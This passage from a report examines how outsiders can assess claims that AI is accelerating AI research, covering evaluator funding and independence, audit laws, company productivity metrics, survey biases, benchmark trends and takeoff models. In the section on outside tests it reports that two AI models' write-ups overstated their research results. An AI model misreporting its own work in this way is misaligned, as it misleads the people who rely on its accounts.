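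Companies could give up some of this power by paying in advance. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about users' posts. Meta can't take the money back, but as Kalkar and colleagues point out, the board still depends on the company for further payments. A longer commitment gives researchers more years to publish unwelcome findings before they have to ask for more money.

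### Self-funding and public money

An organisation with its own reserves can begin research without asking anyone's permission. The research organisation RAND started *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026) itself and paid for it from its own resources, including operating income, unrestricted gifts and returns on its long-term investments. The paper found that AI was already automating significant parts of AI research, but that no publicly disclosed system set its own research agenda or designed its own successor.

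Sarma and colleagues could not determine how much AI was speeding up research. They found no systematic company reporting on the share of research that AI had automated, the computing power that AI-directed experiments used, or how much of the improvement in models came from AI's ideas. RAND's funding let them choose the question freely but did not give them the data to answer it. The lack of reporting is a useful finding, and a researcher hoping for privileged access might have stated it more gently.

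Public money can give researchers outside RAND similar freedom if officials do not choose the results. METR, for instance, receives support from the UK's AI Security Institute and has a small contract with the European AI Office. But governments also have interests in the answer. A ministry that has promised growth from AI might prefer evidence of fast progress, while a regulator seeking a larger budget might prefer evidence of danger. Researchers with several public and charitable funders would find it easier to publish results that one of them dislikes.

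### A voluntary standard for evaluators

AEF-1, a standard from a group called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets conditions for individual evaluations, whoever pays. METR staff contributed to it, and SecureBio helped to develop it. Adan and colleagues describe its main requirements:

- **Access:** evaluators can at least put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally examine its internal workings.
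- **Resources:** they have enough time and computing power to explore and repeat tests.
- **Autonomy:** they control the scope, the methods and the presentation of the results.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, the standard also bars people from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it.

SecureBio's account of how it applies AEF-1 describes a narrow redaction right. Companies can identify confidential business information for removal, but they may not hide a model's performance or an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio redacts anything, it says whether the missing material affects its conclusions. Anthropic's right to remove any non-public information from METR's November study was much broader.

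Evaluators helped write these rules for themselves, so they had an interest in rules they could meet. The bigger limitation is that a company can refuse to work with an evaluator who insists on them. Adan and colleagues observe that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be assessed. It does not address whether the evaluator will still have access to the company's next model.

### Making companies open their records

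Only a law can stop a company from refusing every outsider. In July 2026, Illinois enacted one that requires large frontier developers to undergo annual audits of catastrophic risk from 2028. The auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of the companies. Much will depend on how officials interpret this phrase, because somebody has to pay the auditors. An audit of catastrophic risk also does not have to measure how much AI speeds up research.

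Other measures are weaker or have not passed. Under a law passed in September 2026, California will officially recognise qualified evaluators, but companies will not have to use them. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the US think tank IFP, comes closest to addressing the gap that RAND found. It recommends that Congress require transparency about how companies manage the risks of automated AI research and protect whistleblowers. IFP also wants companies to publish information about trends in automation without waiting for a law.

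The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to share data with researchers who show that their request is necessary and proportionate. A platform can object, but it has to propose another way to meet the need. A similar rule for RSI might let a company protect its secrets by giving researchers yearly totals for algorithmic progress instead of a list of its research techniques.

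Kalkar and colleagues would go further and take the choice of evaluator away from the companies. Companies would have to pay fees into a common fund, as US public companies do to support the body that oversees their auditors. A separate administrator would assign and pay the evaluators. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeating studies, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If important records were still missing, the evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company could not pass by withholding them.

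Four members of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation wrote this proposal, which would guarantee evaluators an income. Their argument about who should choose the evaluator is still sound, and readers can check it against the history of credit ratings. It is harder to be confident about the administrator, who would have great influence over a small field and could come under pressure from politicians as well as companies.

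| Arrangement | Weakness it removes | Weakness it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing company money, as METR does | The company can't threaten to stop paying | The company can withdraw data, models and free tokens; donors may own its shares |
| Taking company money on conditions, as Epoch AI and Apollo Research do | The company can't pay for a particular result | The company chooses the evaluator and may not hire it again |
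| Joint public and industry funding through independent committees, as at HEI | Sponsors can't choose researchers or suppress results | Sponsors influence priorities and can cut the budget |
| A pooled fund with company contributions | Researchers depend less on any one company | Companies can stop contributing, and may share an interest in the answer |
| Self-funding, as in RAND's paper | No outside funder has to approve the question | Researchers may lack company data, and few organisations have the reserves |
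| A voluntary standard such as AEF-1 | Evaluators have agreed minimum terms to insist on | The company can refuse those terms |
| Audits required by law, as in Illinois from 2028 | The company can't refuse all outside scrutiny | The audit may not measure the pace of AI research |
| Compulsory fees and assigned evaluators, as Kalkar and colleagues propose | The company can't choose the evaluator or withhold payment | The administrator may face political or industry pressure |

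## How can outsiders check a claim that AI is speeding up AI research?

Until companies have to open their records, outsiders must judge such claims from what the companies publish, from public benchmark scores and from their own experiments. A careful reader can use these sources to find out what a company measured, discount people's estimates of their own speed, work out the effect of faster tasks on a whole research programme, and compare the result with public data and independent tests.

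### What did the company measure?

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. The same month, OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Neither company measured a speed-up, though either figure is easy to mistake for one.

Anthropic's figure measures how much of the work AI does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, whose researchers listed more than 60 tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, no person is involved. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic rated its work from internal records, including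 Slack messages. In August, 26% of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

These levels do not show how long the tasks took. Claude could lead a task that a person would have finished sooner. The percentage also depends on how the tasks are weighted. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks. Those 26 would take a person one hour each, and the other 74 would take four hours each. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks but only 26 ÷ (26 + 296), or 8%, of the hours of work. And if Claude's tasks are extra ones that nobody would have bothered to do before, it could lead 26% of the tasks without saving anyone time.

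The steep rise since February does not necessarily mean that Claude was contributing 26 times as much by August, because a modest improvement in a model can move many tasks from level 3 to level 4 at about the same time. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledged that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that outside evaluators would monitor key metrics such as these. The evaluators could test the index by rating a random sample of the same records without seeing Anthropic's ratings.

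OpenAI added up the hours its agents ran and divided by eight, so 3.1 agent-workdays means about 25 hours of agent time for every eight hours of human work. If a researcher sets four agents on the same problem for an hour and keeps one answer, all four agent-hours count, including the three that were wasted. A better model that finished the same work in half the time would halve the figure.

OpenAI also published evidence that helps to interpret the number. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with uncertain outcomes. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Each researcher was running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but they also had much more computing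 power. OpenAI warned that overall progress would probably not keep up with these measures.

One of its less prominent findings may be more persuasive because it doesn't depend on anyone estimating their own productivity. Researchers were posting fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal support channels, and a team had stopped holding troubleshooting office hours because attendance fell. This evidence covers only troubleshooting, though, and OpenAI chose which channel to show.

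Outsiders can check a company's own definitions, which news reports often simplify. For example, Scripps News reported that Anthropic dedicates between 6% and 12% of its computing resources to safety monitoring. Mint explained that 6% was the share of computing power for AI research that went to safety work of any kind in one week of July, and 12% was the equivalent share for AI-driven research alone.

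### How far can anyone trust self-reports?

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks from projects they already knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, though sceptics still cite it. It applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people working on familiar code, where an assistant helps least. In METR's next trial, later that year, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, although both results were also consistent with no effect. Both figures probably understate the time saved, because participants withheld some tasks.

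The developers may have kept overestimating their speed after the slowdown ended. They thought tasks took 0.8 times as long as usual when they took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of 1.19 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.5. Dividing a newer self-reported speedup by 1.5 quickly shows how much an error of that size would matter, but it is not a correction, because nobody knows whether other people using better tools make the same mistake.

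Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked separately how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work had become (value). A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. That is a large gain in speed, but it adds little value if the dashboard hardly matters to the project.

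The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the median increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. On one of the value questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR considers value closer to what matters for AI progress. A company that asks only about speed will probably get a higher number than one that asks about value.

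The sample was far from representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer. METR looked at the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

METR's own staff reported the lowest gains of any group. They knew about the 2025 trial, which may have made them more realistic or led them to overcorrect. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation but can't rule out the second, so staff estimates can't replace measurement, even when the staff are sceptical.

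Anthropic's staff gave far higher estimates. In informal polls and interviews, those using the company's best internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reported that METR called the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because individual gains do not produce an equal gain for the whole company.

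Companies' official statements can also understate the speedup, as METR believes Anthropic's August risk report did. Automatically halving every company figure would have made that error worse.

To improve surveys, METR recommends asking about value and asking managers or productivity researchers about the people they work with. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR suggests repeating this question while actually taking the tools away from some people, which would discourage exaggeration.

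### From faster tasks to faster research

An accurate figure for how much AI speeds up certain tasks does not show how much it speeds up research as a whole. Suppose a project takes 100 hours without AI, and AI makes 30 hours of that work 12 times as fast. Those 30 hours shrink to 2.5 and the other 70 are unchanged, so the project now takes 72.5 hours. The whole project is about 1.4 times as fast (100 ÷ 72.5).

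If a share *s* of the work runs *k* times as fast, the whole runs 1 ÷ (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*) times as fast, a rule computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If AI made 90% of the work 12 times as fast, for example, the whole would run about 5.7 times as fast. Doubling the overall pace means saving 50 of every 100 hours of work. At 12 times the speed, AI saves 11/12 of an hour on each hour of work it helps with, so it would have to help with 50 ÷ (11/12), or about 55, of those hours.

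| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Those tasks run 3 times as fast | 12 times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 55% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.7 | 10 |

In the first row, going from 12 times as fast to instant makes almost no difference. When AI helps with only a small part of the work, the size of that part matters much more than how fast AI does individual tasks.

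The 26% figure is hard to interpret as a speedup. By the formula, if Claude led 26% of the work measured in hours, did it instantly and helped with nothing else, research would run 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). But Claude also collaborates on most of the remaining work, so the true speedup could be well above that.

The calculation assumes, among other things, that *s* is a share of the time the work took *before* AI. People can more easily observe how they spend their time now. If tasks that run 12 times as fast take up 30% of researchers' time today, without AI they would have taken 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 times as long as all the work takes now. Adding the other 0.7 gives a speed-up of 4.3, compared with 1.4 if the 30% is the share before AI.

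Using 12 for *k* is also generous, because that number came from people's impressions of their whole jobs, while the formula needs the measured speed-up on the tasks where AI helps. If the true figure is 3, AI would have to help with 75% of the work, instead of 55%, to double the pace. METR's estimate that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before roughly fits either combination.

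The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another, that people do the same mix of work as before, and that quality does not change. Waiting for experiments counts as part of the share of the work that AI does not speed up. If researchers spend 40% of a project waiting for computing power, an assistant can make the project at most 2.5 times as fast, unless it also reduces the number or length of the experiments.

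AI can also lengthen some steps. Anthropic found that human code review became the bottleneck once Claude generated more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If AI added 10 hours of checking to the 72.5-hour project, the speed-up would drop from 1.4 to 1.2.

The formula leaves out some ways a company can adapt. It might move people from coding to review, or use faster coding to run many small experiments before choosing a large one. Those changes could raise the speed-up above the calculated figure. The calculation is most useful for testing whether a claim is plausible and identifying which missing number matters most.

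Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automated AI research, including many of the missing numbers. The table lists the metrics most useful for checking a claimed speed-up.

| Metric | What it would help to show | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | The share of work that AI speeds up | Companies, with tracking software designed by outsiders |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | How much faster the tasks become | Companies, with considerable effort |
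| How companies divide their computing power | Whether experiments are the bottleneck | Companies; outsiders can make estimates from public sources |
| Number of researchers | Whether hiring could explain faster progress | Companies; outsiders can make estimates from public sources |
| Share of research spending that goes on capital | Whether computers are replacing labour | Companies, perhaps reporting confidentially to governments |
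| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI has moved beyond carrying out instructions | Companies, perhaps reporting confidentially to governments |

Chan and colleagues caution that no single metric tracks automation perfectly. For example, a rise in the number of researchers would weaken the case that AI caused an acceleration, but only if the new hires worked on improving models.

### Looking for acceleration in public data

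If AI is greatly speeding up research, models should eventually improve faster too. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for this in April with four measures of released models:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long the task takes people
- an index of mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

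Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date. A flexible curve can fit old data well and still be useless for prediction. Epoch therefore fitted the curves to earlier results and compared their predictions with later results, then added another result to the earlier set and repeated the test. It decided in advance that six-month predictions would be its main test, so it could not pick whichever period gave the most exciting answer.

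Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Their data best fit separate straight lines for older models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not focused on training models for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of earlier WeirdML data, so it could have missed a change.

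Epoch checked whether its conclusions depended on how it prepared the data. One version used only models that set a new record, and another used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Epoch also tried two daily versions, one of which filled in gradual progress between records, because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster improvement. The main conclusions held in all four versions. Epoch also removed individual results, or blocks of the daily data, to see whether a different curve would then fit best. Several accelerating curves fit about equally well, so the finding that progress sped up is better supported than any particular rate.

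This was good evidence that progress had sped up, but not that AI had caused it. The change coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, when developers were also using more computing power to run models and more reinforcement learning to train them. People could have made all of those changes without much help from AI. Steady progress, in turn, wouldn't show that AI was contributing little. If new discoveries are getting harder, AI could be doing a great deal of useful research and only keeping progress at its old rate.

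The three measures that show acceleration also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and training is easier. Epoch warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

Another weakness of public data is that companies decide when to release their models. Suppose a company's best internal models gain 20 points a year on some index, twice the old rate of 10. Over a year, the company lengthens the delay between finishing a model and releasing it from two months to six. Its released models then show only eight months of internal progress, or about 13 points, so progress appears to be 1.3 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast.

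If the internal rate never changed but the company shortened the delay from six months to two, its released models would show 16 months of progress at the old rate, also about 13 points. An outsider would see the same public scores in both cases. The dates when models finished training would distinguish the two cases, and a company could publish those dates without revealing research techniques. METR avoided this problem at Anthropic because it could include unreleased models.

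The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae. If models now gain 20 points a year, progress is 2 times as fast as an old rate of 10 points a year, but only 1.4 times as fast as an old rate of 14. A critic should ask for the result with several starting dates.

### Tests that the company does not run

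Outsiders can also test directly whether AI can do research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

If the human method cut the computing needed to train a model from 100 hours to 60, for example, a result of 15% would cut it to 94 hours, and a result of 2% to just over 99. The models made some progress, but far less than the human researchers.

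The unseen method is the best feature of the design, because a model could not succeed by remembering the answer. The score is also easy to understand, since people had already shown how large a gain was possible. Both models' write-ups overstated their results, which is a reason not to rely on AI agents' accounts of their own research.

Epoch's test covered one problem, and the models had to solve it without people. At Anthropic, AI mostly assists researchers who choose the direction, so it could be speeding up their work considerably even if it would fail Epoch's test. The same limitation applies to the agent failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed. Both studies are better evidence against fully autonomous research in 2026 than against a large speed-up.

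Epoch also tried two newer models, which did better but did not fully solve the task. These models had already been exposed to the human method, so some of their improvement may have come from that exposure instead of research ability. Holdout problems, like the 50 planned for FrontierMath, become less useful as their answers spread, so testers need a supply of new ones. They can publish a digital fingerprint of each problem in advance, which does not reveal the problem but lets anyone confirm later that it did not change.

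Researchers could also preregister their studies by publishing the tasks, the measure of success and the rule for excluding failed runs before seeing any results. In the invented study near the beginning of this report, the team leader could raise the speed-up from 1.3 to 2 by removing five slow runs. A rule written beforehand, such as repeating any run with a logged network fault and keeping all the others, would have settled which runs to count before anyone knew how that would affect the result.

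The plan should also give the number of tasks. Suppose about one in six similar tasks takes more than 2.2 times as long as is typical. Researchers would then need about 21 tasks with AI and 21 without for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in speed at the usual 5% significance level. For the same chance of detecting a 1.3-fold speed-up, they would need about 146 of each. A small trial that finds "no significant effect" may therefore have missed a speed-up that would matter a great deal over several years.

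Researchers who disagree could run such a trial together. Someone who expects AI to double the pace of research and someone who expects a 20% gain could each choose half the tasks. They would agree on graders who aren't told which work used AI, and write down what result would change their minds. They may still interpret the result differently, but neither could object that the other chose all the tasks.

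The checklist below works for company announcements and sceptical studies alike.

| Question | How AI's help could look too large | How it could look too small |
|---|---|---|
| What did the researchers count? | Lines of code or agent hours, which can rise without better research | Only work that AI does alone, leaving out its help to people |
| Who made the estimate? | Enthusiastic users guessing at their own speed | Staff who expect to find that AI is overrated |
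| Which tasks did they include? | Only well-specified tasks with quick scores | Few of the tasks on which people most want AI's help |
| Which models did they test? | Models trained on the test problems | Models that are a year out of date |
| How did they get from tasks to research? | They treated a faster task as a faster research programme | They used today's share of time where the formula needs the share before AI |
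| What was the baseline? | An unusually slow period | An unusually fast period |
| Did release dates affect the trend? | The company began releasing models sooner | The company held its best models back for longer |
| Which results did they leave out? | Runs in which AI failed in ordinary ways | Successes that the graders dismissed as luck |
| How large was the sample? | One striking result chosen from many | Too few tasks to detect a moderate gain |
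| What would the authors lose by being wrong? | Investment or a job at an AI company | A reputation for predicting slow progress |

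## How can outsiders tell whether a takeoff model assumes its conclusion?

Trials and benchmark scores can show how much AI is speeding up research today. Forecasting a takeoff also requires a model of what happens next, and two modellers can reach opposite answers from the same data by making different assumptions. Most of these models come from the economics of innovation and share one short equation, so a reader who understands it can check many of them.

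### The equation behind most takeoff models

Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured for example by how much work a model can do with a fixed amount of computing power. In the standard model, *A* grows at the rate

k × L^λ × A^(−β)

where *L* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make software improve twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make it improve only about 1.5 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* slows growth by about 30% unless the company adds researchers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same equation for technology as a whole.

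If AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* rises in proportion to *A*. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Growth accelerates only if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Economists call r the returns to research.

The two cases below differ only in β. In both, the first doubling takes six months.

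| λ | β | r | Each doubling takes | Length of the eleventh doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 times as long as the last | 3 months |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 times as long as the last | 17 months |

A modest change in one uncertain number turns a takeoff into a slowdown.

Even when r is above 1, the speed of the takeoff depends on λ. Chan and colleagues' calculation that progress becomes ten times faster within about 17 months uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, the averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, caps λ at 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and about 37 months if λ were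 0.6.

A model that makes *L* proportional to *A* also assumes that AI can do the whole job, so it can show what would follow if AI automated research but can't be evidence that AI will. The assumption also treats making AI more capable as equivalent to running more copies of it. As Tadepalli points out, this implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Chan and colleagues call the assumption "potentially questionable" for gains in ability, but they note that it could lead to either an overestimate or an underestimate. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, smarter models would help more than the equation implies.

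### Adding limited computing power

AI researchers, like human ones, need computing power for experiments. Economists often combine labour *L* and computing power *K* into a single effective input:

(0.5 L^ρ + 0.5 K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The two 0.5s give labour and computing equal weight. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are interchangeable. If ρ is negative, a company needs both, and a shortage of either holds it back.

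If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows without limit, which leaves (0.5 K^ρ)^(1/ρ), or 2^(−1/ρ) × K. If ρ is −1, the effective input can never exceed 2K, however many AI researchers the company runs. If ρ is −0.25, the ceiling is 16K. The table starts with both inputs equal to 1 and increases only labour.

| Research labour | Effective input if ρ = −1 | If ρ = −0.25 | If ρ = 0 |
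|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 times as much | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | Unlimited |

After a tenfold increase in labour, the values in the last two columns are still close. A company could therefore automate much of its research before it could tell from its data whether it was heading for a ceiling.

Sceptics at Epoch AI illustrated the problem with a study of US manufacturing that implies a ρ of about −0.4, which would cap AI progress at about six times its present pace. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2025) argues that manufacturing is a poor guide because studies of it measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. He adds that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company with a fixed stock of chips can run more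 experiments.

Davidson also infers ρ from the result it would imply. He finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible, which rules out any ρ below about −0.3, and concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This is reasonable if he has separate evidence about the ceiling, and he did ask AI researchers what they could do with abundant labour. But the estimate then depends on those conversations, and the formula adds no independent support for a reader who distrusts them. Davidson is open about how tentative this is. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could produce the equivalent of 100,000 times as much training compute in under a year, and he says that his earlier report's assumption of ρ = 0 was probably a bit too high.

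Some evidence from AI research itself supports the sceptics. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and test.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily the two inputs can replace each other. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to cheaper computing by using much more of it per employee, the inputs are easy to substitute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ), and a σ below 1 means there is a ceiling.

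Their first version gave a σ of 2.58, so there would be no ceiling. The second version used the same 27 yearly observations but assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs, which cost more as models grow. It gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

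The second result depends heavily on an assumption about research computing. Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly figures for it, so they set it at one-third of training computing for every company and year, which keeps the number of large experiments a company can run constant in their data. They warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed much over time. They don't claim to know which version is right, so a modeller who cites only one of the two numbers is choosing a conclusion the paper doesn't settle.

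### Published estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) had their best data for computer chess, where they found an r of 0.825 but could not rule out 1. At Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put r between 1 and 4, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden later chose a central value of 1.2. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) produced several estimates for Epoch AI. The table includes the most recent one, from Tadepalli. The ranges are not all the same kind of interval.

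| Study | Central estimate | Range | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Eth and Davidson | None given | 1–4 | Several areas of software |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Number of papers on computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Number of papers on language |
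| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Cost of running models; staff growth |

Only one central estimate has an interval wholly above 1, and that result depends on using published papers to measure research effort. For language models, Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power. Dividing their figure for software growth by their figure for the growth of those inputs gives an r of about 0.96. Counting language papers leaves out ideas borrowed from computer vision, and counting only OpenAI's inputs leaves out the academic research it builds on.

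These estimates also assume that automation increases the whole research input, when it would increase only the labour. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing accounts for about two-thirds of the input. Even with ρ at 0, where there is no ceiling, that would divide each of their estimates by three. The estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.63, and none of the others would exceed 1.

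Several well-known documents draw on the same few studies. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, uses a default r of 1.25, citing Erdil and colleagues' results across several fields. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the same study the most detailed to date. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible but that the evidence is inconclusive. Someone who treated the study and these two documents as separate support for an r near 1 would be counting the study three times.

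### Two models from autumn 2026

Tadepalli's model doesn't start from full automation. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing. Each has its own version of r, and a software intelligence explosion requires both to be above 1. People become the bottleneck if capability lags, and if efficiency lags, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

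Tadepalli puts the returns for capability at 3.45 and for efficiency at 1.07. He then drew all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He says this is not a 49% probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges he chose. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which could prevent an explosion in some of those draws.

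In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask how much each gain in AI's ability contributes to the next. They multiply the return to research, which they set at 1, by the extra research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index and by 6.5, the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1, so each point has to raise research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

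Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain has been about 9% for each point of model improvement. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity while its models improved by 16 points, and 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. The researchers think the staff probably exaggerated, in which case the true figure is lower. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself, though the gain per point seems to be rising.

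### How to audit a takeoff model

An audit begins with a list of what the modeller assumed, including anything the equations leave out. For most takeoff models, the list would cover whether AI does all the research, how AI ability converts into a number of researchers, the values of λ and β, the role of computing power, and whether these values stay constant. The last assumption is easy to overlook. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, so AI can at most double that efficiency. Many such improvements could produce a burst of progress that looks like a takeoff and then stops.

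Next, the auditor changes one number at a time to see which can reverse the conclusion. The table shows the results for Tadepalli's model, using the ranges he gives. An explosion occurs only if the returns in the last column stay above 1.

| Input | Range | Returns across that range |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in efficiency | 1.5 to 7.5 times | Efficiency: 0.5 to 2.3 |
| Yearly growth in research staff | 1.9 to 3.2 times | Efficiency: 1.4 to 0.8 |
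| Index of how research time is spread across short and long tasks | 0.52 to 1.87 | Capability: 1.4 to 4.9 |
| Elasticity of substitution between tasks | 0 to 0.83 | Capability: 1.4 to 7.9 |
| Share of the growth in AI's task length that comes from software | 31% to 71% | Capability: 2.3 to 5.4 |
| Yearly growth in the length of tasks AI can do | 4.8 to 10.6 times | Capability: 2.8 to 4.2 |

Only the first two inputs can reverse the result alone. Tadepalli's own analysis is consistent with this, attributing 45% of the uncertainty to efficiency growth. An explosion occurred in none of the draws from the slowest fifth of the range for efficiency growth and in 85% of those from the fastest fifth. His central value for efficiency growth is an average of four estimates. Using only the one that measures the cost of running models, the quantity his theory requires, would raise the efficiency returns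 from 1.07 to about 1.36. He averaged it with the other three because it comes from a small set of openly available models over a short period.

Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion is just as sensitive to its assumptions. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list a published estimate of ten times. Using the higher estimate would raise the return to research from 1 to about 2.1 and lower the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration from 15% to about 7%. The estimated 9% would then be enough. But they also assume that research effort triples each year, and faster growth in effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so the assumption that effort triples may already be out of date.

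Changing a model's parameter values doesn't test the form of its equation. If the pace of software progress scales with the number of researchers raised to the power λ, and λ is 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make software improve about 63 times as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers an alternative in which the pace depends on the logarithm of research effort. Going from a thousand researchers to a million would then only double it. Historical data can't easily distinguish the two forms, because nobody has multiplied a field's researchers by a thousand in a few years.

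The auditor should also check the arithmetic and the sources of the data. *GATE*'s documentation divides a λ of 0.4 by 1.25 to get β, but uses a λ of 0.14 to set the starting productivity of software research. With a λ of 0.14 and the same β, r would be about 0.44 instead of 1.25. This may be only a slip in the documentation, and the modellers could resolve it by stating which value the program uses.

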